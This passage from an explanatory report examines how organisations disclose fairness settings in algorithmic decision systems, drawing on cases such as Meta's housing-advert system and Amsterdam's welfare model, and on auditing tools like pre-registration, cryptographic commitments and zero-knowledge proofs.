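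While examining the results of Guidehouse's tests, Meta also discovered that its software had been drawing some samples with too few users. In the last weeks of 2023, about 27% of samples contained fewer users than the system had requested. Guidehouse calculated that this fault could not have changed its conclusion, because Meta had beaten each target by more than the possible error.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented the reviewer's first report as an important step towards a fairer advertising system. Meta extended the system to job and credit adverts and then, according to Imana and colleagues, planned to add insurance and other financial products from January 2025.

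The system's present status is unclear. The Justice Department told the court that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. Its page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the most recent from October 2024 and revised that December. If the settlement ended on schedule, it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets, report its results or keep the system running.

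### Did publication change the systems?

All four systems changed, but publication was rarely the main cause.

| System | Why outsiders could read the choice | What changed | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | A register entry, a records request and the city's help to reporters | The city stopped using it | The city's own pilot |
| Lung score | Public rule-making | The weight on distance rose by half | HRSA's analysis of out-of-sequence transplants |
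| Upstart | An agreement with two advocacy groups | Upstart improved its testing but rejected the monitor's model | A monitor that could test the model |
| Meta | The settlement of a lawsuit | Gaps in housing adverts narrowed | Targets that a court could enforce |

In each case the change came from someone who had detailed information and the power to act, or at least a formal role in the process. This fits Ananny and Crawford's argument that seeing inside a system does not give people the power to change it. The academics who showed that a simpler method could reach more people than Meta's had no such power, and neither did the patients who objected to the new lung weights.

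Publication may still have had less visible effects. Amsterdam's officials received the reporters' request before the pilot began and knew that outsiders would examine the results. That could have made it harder to continue with a failing system, although its poor performance was reason enough to stop. Upstart might have adopted fewer recommendations if the monitor's reports had been private. Neither possibility can be tested, because nobody can observe how the same organisation would have acted in secret.

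The two private companies disclosed only under pressure. Meta was settling a lawsuit, and Upstart was responding to advocacy groups, although it agreed to the monitorship. The public bodies were more willing. Amsterdam had to answer a records request, but it went further and ran tests for reporters, and the lung network consulted patients as part of its normal process. No company in these four cases decided on its own to publish a tolerance and the tradeoff it involved.

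Legal pressure also seems to have made disclosure more precise. Meta and the Justice Department had to agree on numbers because a court cannot enforce a promise to be fairer. The lung network needed exact weights to rank patients. Amsterdam's register entry could stay vague because nothing depended on its wording.

### Gaming, copying and lawsuits

None of the accounts of these four systems describes applicants gaming a fairness setting. This is unsurprising for most of the settings, since a patient cannot change their blood type to earn more points, and a welfare applicant gains nothing from knowing that the city reweighted its training data. Smart Check's pilot also lasted only three months, so people had little time to learn how to exploit it.

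The organisations that run or use the systems had more opportunity. Meta could in principle meet its targets without reaching any more women, because the targets count showings instead of people. If the adjustment makes each person more expensive to reach, housing advertisers have a reason to avoid it. They could leave the housing label off their adverts, although Meta checks for this and refuses to run adverts that lack the label. Bypassing the lung ranking is a different problem, because a hospital or organ agency can ignore the sequence whether or not it knows the weights.

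No account reports a competitor copying a setting either. The organisers of the Upstart monitorship would have welcomed some copying, since the joint statement describes the work as a guidepost for testing across the lending industry. Meta published a technical paper on its system, but the bid adjustments are useful only to a company with a similar advert auction. The lung network and the city had no competitors.

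The effect of disclosure on lawsuits is harder to assess. Meta's disclosure resulted from a lawsuit, and the company now faces another over adverts for education. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that the Variance Reduction System did not cover education, so the plaintiffs are challenging the lack of an adjustment, not one that Meta disclosed. Still, a company that publicly narrows gaps in housing adverts will find it harder to argue that it could not do the same elsewhere.

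Upstart took the greatest legal risk. Its monitor said publicly that a less discriminatory model would probably have been viable, which is close to what a plaintiff in a disparate impact case must prove. The reports and press coverage of the monitorship mention no lawsuit that relied on this statement. That would not reassure a cautious lawyer much, because rejected borrowers may not know the reports exist and many disputes settle privately.

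### How much four cases can prove

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often publication causes harm. Even if they were a random sample of all published fairness settings and none led to serious gaming, the true rate of serious gaming could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. If one disclosure in five led to serious gaming, a random sample of four would still include no such case 41% of the time.

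The four cases are also not a random sample. All four left enough documents for outsiders to study, which excludes organisations that published a line on a website and got no response, or that considered disclosure and decided against it. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. Meta proposed and paid its reviewer, and Upstart helped to write the statement about its own dispute. The systems also differ so much that a result in one may not apply to another. For example, a bank can learn little about the legal risk of publishing its approval rates from a lung network with fixed weights.

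A single case can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. The lung score shows that an organisation can publish exact weights for life-and-death decisions and keep operating. Meta's settlement shows that a private company can work to public numerical targets while keeping the rest of its model secret. At least one of the four cases conflicts with the claim that publication always leads to gaming, and at least one conflicts with the claim that it always improves a system.

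## How can anyone check that a disclosure is true?

A disclosure can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the training programme never held its lottery, so it admits 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Its managers could write that admitted people from both groups finish at fairly similar rates, 79% and 72%, and that a score of 60% means the same thing for everyone. Both are true, but a reader would not guess from them that the impact ratio is 0.625.

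### Choosing what to report

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare choosing a fairness metric because it gives a favorable result to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result. They trained a model on an American health survey to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared Black and white people on 12 metrics. Four metrics indicated bias against white people and the other eight against Black people. A developer could truthfully report whichever metric it preferred.

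A developer can also hide a gap by testing many other traits alongside it. In the same data, the true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. But the survey covered 134 yes-or-no traits, and statisticians who test many traits widen their intervals because some gaps will look large by chance. After that correction, the interval ran from 33.4 points in one direction to 9.3 in the other, so it included zero. A developer who tested race alongside 133 traits that nobody had asked about could report no statistically significant gap.

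The choice of people to measure matters as much as the choice of metric. Suppose the programme selects 80% of A and 60% of B, a true ratio of 0.75, and the company wants to claim 0.8. A random sample of 500 people from each group would give a ratio of 0.8 or more about 6% of the time. If the company drew ten such samples and published the best, the chance of getting at least 0.8 would rise to 48%. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a hand-picked sample can look representative and fair when the full data are unfair. It recommends large samples and advises auditors not to let the company choose them.

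A disclosure can also describe a model that the developer has since replaced. Without a date and a version number, a reader cannot tell.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting a system as fairer than it is through selective or misleading evidence. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested a form that uses explanations. They imagined a company whose model is too complicated to read and that must explain its decisions to people who accuse it of discrimination.

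Researchers used census data to build a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people demanding an explanation, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers then had software search for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could publish such a list as a summary of how its system works and truthfully say that it matches nine in ten of the system's decisions, but the list would hide more than half of the gap by differing from the system on the rest.

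Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. For every rejected woman they examined in the census data, the researchers found a list of rules that gave her the same result and showed no gap among people similar to her. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that a misleading explanation can also work for people it was not designed for, which makes it harder to detect.

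These experiments give good reason to distrust a simplified explanation unless the developer also publishes the real system's results. With both sets of results, readers could see that the rule list's gap was 5.8 points while the model's was 13.

### What an auditor can see

An outside auditor can measure those results, but what else the auditor learns depends on access. *Access Denied* (2025) describes four levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit cases and read the answers. White-box access opens up the whole model, and grey-box access opens up part of it. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding records, such as documentation and internal tests. For the training programme's lottery, the differences would look like this:

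| What the auditor gets | What the auditor could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test applications | Selection rates of about 80% and 64% | The target, and whether real applicants get the same treatment |
| The model and the decision rule | The three bands, and the 28% lottery that only B can enter | Why the managers chose 28%, and what else they tried |
| Development records | The target of 0.8, the rejected entrance test and who decided | Anything that nobody wrote down |

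An auditor can measure a gap by testing the system from outside, if they can submit many cases. With 200 test applications from each group, the margin of error on the programme's 16-point gap would be about 9 points either way. With 2,000 from each, it would be under 3 points.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared these resources in experiments with more than a thousand small models. When they estimated the gap in selection rates between two groups, submitting more cases usually reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers.

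The results were different when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in another case's answer. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many cases they submitted. An auditor with access to the model's raw scores and internal calculations averaged about 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models were tiny and the data invented, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's credit model.

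Faked answers are a serious problem because a developer needs only a few to mislead an auditor. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in a test of 400 people, split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of the gap. If the auditor mixes in 20 cases whose real answers are already known, and the developer cannot recognise them, the auditor would catch two changed answers about 10% of the time and 20 changed answers 64% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the developer answer a much larger set of cases, with encryption hiding which ones count, so that the developer would have to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap.

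A developer could also answer honestly and change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out a formula for the worst case. By their formula, if an auditor checks 200 of the training programme's 2,000 applicants, a later model could treat all 200 exactly as before and still widen the gap from 16 points to 80. The changes they managed with real types of model were smaller. Checking more people reduces the risk, but proof that the model hasn't changed would be better.

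None of this testing reveals the options that a developer rejected. An auditor needs the development records to find those, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders still have very limited access to source code, training data and internal test results at the leading AI companies. Someone can also write records after the event, a weakness that models don't have.

### Fixing the test in advance

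Medical researchers often register a study's main measure before they collect data, so they cannot switch to a more flattering one later. Developers could do the same with a fairness metric, as Meding and Hagendorff recommend. The training programme would file a dated statement that it will compare selection rates, accept an impact ratio of 0.8 or more, and test the next 2,000 applicants. The draft European standard prEN 18283 similarly requires developers to set tolerances before testing.

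Two recent protocols show how this works. The public registration for *Qistas* (2026), a method for testing language models, is dated 29 October 2026 and lists the hypotheses, the rule for repeating a test and what the researchers will not test, so a later omission is easy to spot. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires an auditor to choose the metric, the tests and the tolerance before looking at the data. A system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, so the burden of proof is on the company, as in the European draft.

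Registration cannot stop a developer from testing its system privately and then registering the metric on which it does best. Testing the system on future applicants helps, because nobody can see their results in advance. Registration also doesn't ensure that the tolerance is reasonable. A developer could register a minimum impact ratio of 0.5, which allows one group to be selected at half the rate of another, and truthfully report meeting it.

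### Locking in a number

Some developers won't want to publish a setting before they use it. A cryptographic commitment lets them fix it now and reveal it later. The training programme could make one as follows:

1. The managers write "Target 0.80, lottery 28%" and add a long random number.
2. They put this text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a string of characters of fixed length. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string.
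3. They publish the string or give it to a regulator, which establishes the date.
4. When somebody asks to check the setting, they reveal the text and the random number. Anyone can put these through the same formula and see whether the string matches.

The random number stops anyone from working out the percentage from the string. Without it, an applicant could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. The managers also cannot claim a different percentage later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same string.

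A developer can commit to a whole model in the same way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that commits to its claims model during an audit. A customer can later demand proof that this same model decided their claim, which would prevent the switch that Verma and colleagues describe. For rules and records that have to stay secret, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes storing commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that officials cannot backdate them.

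By itself, a commitment proves only that the developer wrote something down by a certain date. The managers could commit to 28% and run a 10% lottery. They could also publish commitments to five different targets and reveal only the one they met, so a regulator should accept only one commitment per system.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple version uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million.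 After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues also proposed using such tools to hold decision systems to account. An abstract for a talk on the work, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, describes combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that an overseer can check decisions afterwards even if part of the policy stays secret. For a fairness claim, the steps would be:

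1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor chooses the test applicants and only then shows them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model on them and announces the result, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8.
4. The developer's software turns the whole calculation into equations that the model's hidden numbers must satisfy, and represents those equations as curves.
5. The auditor's software checks the curves at points it picks at random.

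The last step works because two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of degree 1,000 meet at most 1,000 times. If the developer has cheated anywhere, its curve differs from the correct one, and the two will almost certainly have different values at a point picked at random from billions of billions. The developer masks its numbers with random ones, so the auditor's checks reveal nothing about the model.

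### How large a model can be

These proofs used to be too slow for most models, but they have improved quickly. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove a model's fairness score. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove that small changes to one person's data would not change the decision, which is close to the idea of treating similar people similarly. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a language model does on texts the auditor picks, and say the same method can compare two groups.

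| System | Model size (adjustable numbers) | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 million | 343 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2.9 million | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

The times are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a laptop while Liang and colleagues used a powerful graphics processor. The language-model times are also for a single text of about a page. They cover the main operations rather than the complete proof, and Liang and colleagues added them up from separate tests on artificial inputs. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, a proof covering 2,000 job applications at 50 seconds each would take about 28 hours, which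 is slow but possible for an annual audit.

Many decision systems are far smaller. Zhang and colleagues needed only 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression, a simple type of model that lenders have long used, so speed is no longer a good reason not to check these models.

A bigger concern is how little the proof establishes. To save time, Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the gap from the model's hidden numbers and general statistics about the population, instead of running the model on test cases. This limit, which they report as a score, is very loose. One network trained on census data had a real gap of 0.7 percentage points and a score of 54.79. Another had a gap of 9.5 points and a score of 56.99. No gap can exceed 1 (100 percentage points) on the score's scale, so neither score works as a limit, and the two scores are close even though one gap is more than 13 times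 the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the looseness and suggest comparing each score with those of public models of the same design. That would still tell a reader little about the impact ratio.

*OATH* (2024) checks a sample of the answers that a system gave to real users, which is slower but more informative. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for a model with 42.5 million adjustable numbers. *ZKBoost* (2026) instead proves that a developer trained a model on particular data by a stated method. It covers XGBoost, a popular type of model that combines many decision trees. Extending this kind of proof could show that a developer used the training weights it disclosed.

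### When a valid proof misleads

Luck and colleagues showed that a developer can pass an audit with a valid proof and an inaccurate model. Their model met a requirement of 99% accuracy on the auditor's data, but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases from the same population. The cryptography worked as intended, but the audit was vulnerable because the developer knew the test data before committing to a model. Six of the nine published proof systems they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

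Their remedy is to test on fresh data independent of the model and its training. The auditor also has to stop using the data once the developer has learned much about them. Liang and colleagues protect against the same trick by making the developer commit first.

Even fresh data from last year may not resemble next year's applicants. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair in tests but not in its pilot. A zero-knowledge proof of the test result would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the pilot result. A proof also can't correct errors in the records. If the training programme's files miss many people from B who finished, a proof about true positive rates will include the same error.

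Some claims do not depend on test data. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short summary of the work by Kroll and colleagues, recommends looking for invariants, facts that hold for every input. "The score does not use group membership" is one, and a developer could prove it for every possible applicant. But the training programme's original rule does not use group membership either, and its impact ratio is 0.625.

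No proof can show that the trade-off was right, either. A proof can confirm an impact ratio of 0.8 whether the programme reached it by admitting 140 more people from B or by turning away 175 from A. Kim, replying to Kroll and colleagues, argued that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from society rather than from code. An auditor can confirm that the managers stopped at 28%, but people need to see the managers' reasons and the options they rejected to judge whether they should have stopped there.

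### A public summary and a restricted record

The public needs less detail than an auditor, so tiered disclosure gives the public a summary and lets auditors, regulators and courts see the full record. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers of advanced AI models, with basic access for a minor update and deeper access for a large jump in ability. A regulator could likewise demand more disclosure from a benefits agency than from a shop that sorts a few job applications.

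A great advantage of full publication is that nobody has to trust the official reviewer. Academics found a flaw in Meta's housing adjustment that its official reviewer could not have detected, and state auditors found possible violations that New York City's enforcement agency had missed. A restricted record is of little use if the people allowed to read it are careless or have no power to ask for more information.

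Some material has to stay restricted. Applicants' files are private, and some features of a model may be trade secrets. The auditor's test data must also stay secret until the developer has committed to its model, or the test will be useless for checking the developer's claims.

The main danger of two tiers is that the summary may be more flattering than the record, as Amsterdam's register entry was. A developer could reduce this danger by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full record alongside the summary. In a later dispute, a court could check that nobody had altered the record, and an auditor who had read both could state publicly whether the summary matched the record. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a similar arrangement for secret surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they had done,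 prove that their actions were consistent, and release only the totals.

The restricted part of a disclosure about fairness settings can be small. The training programme could publish its whole notice for experts and restrict only the applicants' files and the details of its scoring model. A lender might also restrict anything competitors could use. Neither would have a good reason to keep the tolerance out of the summary.
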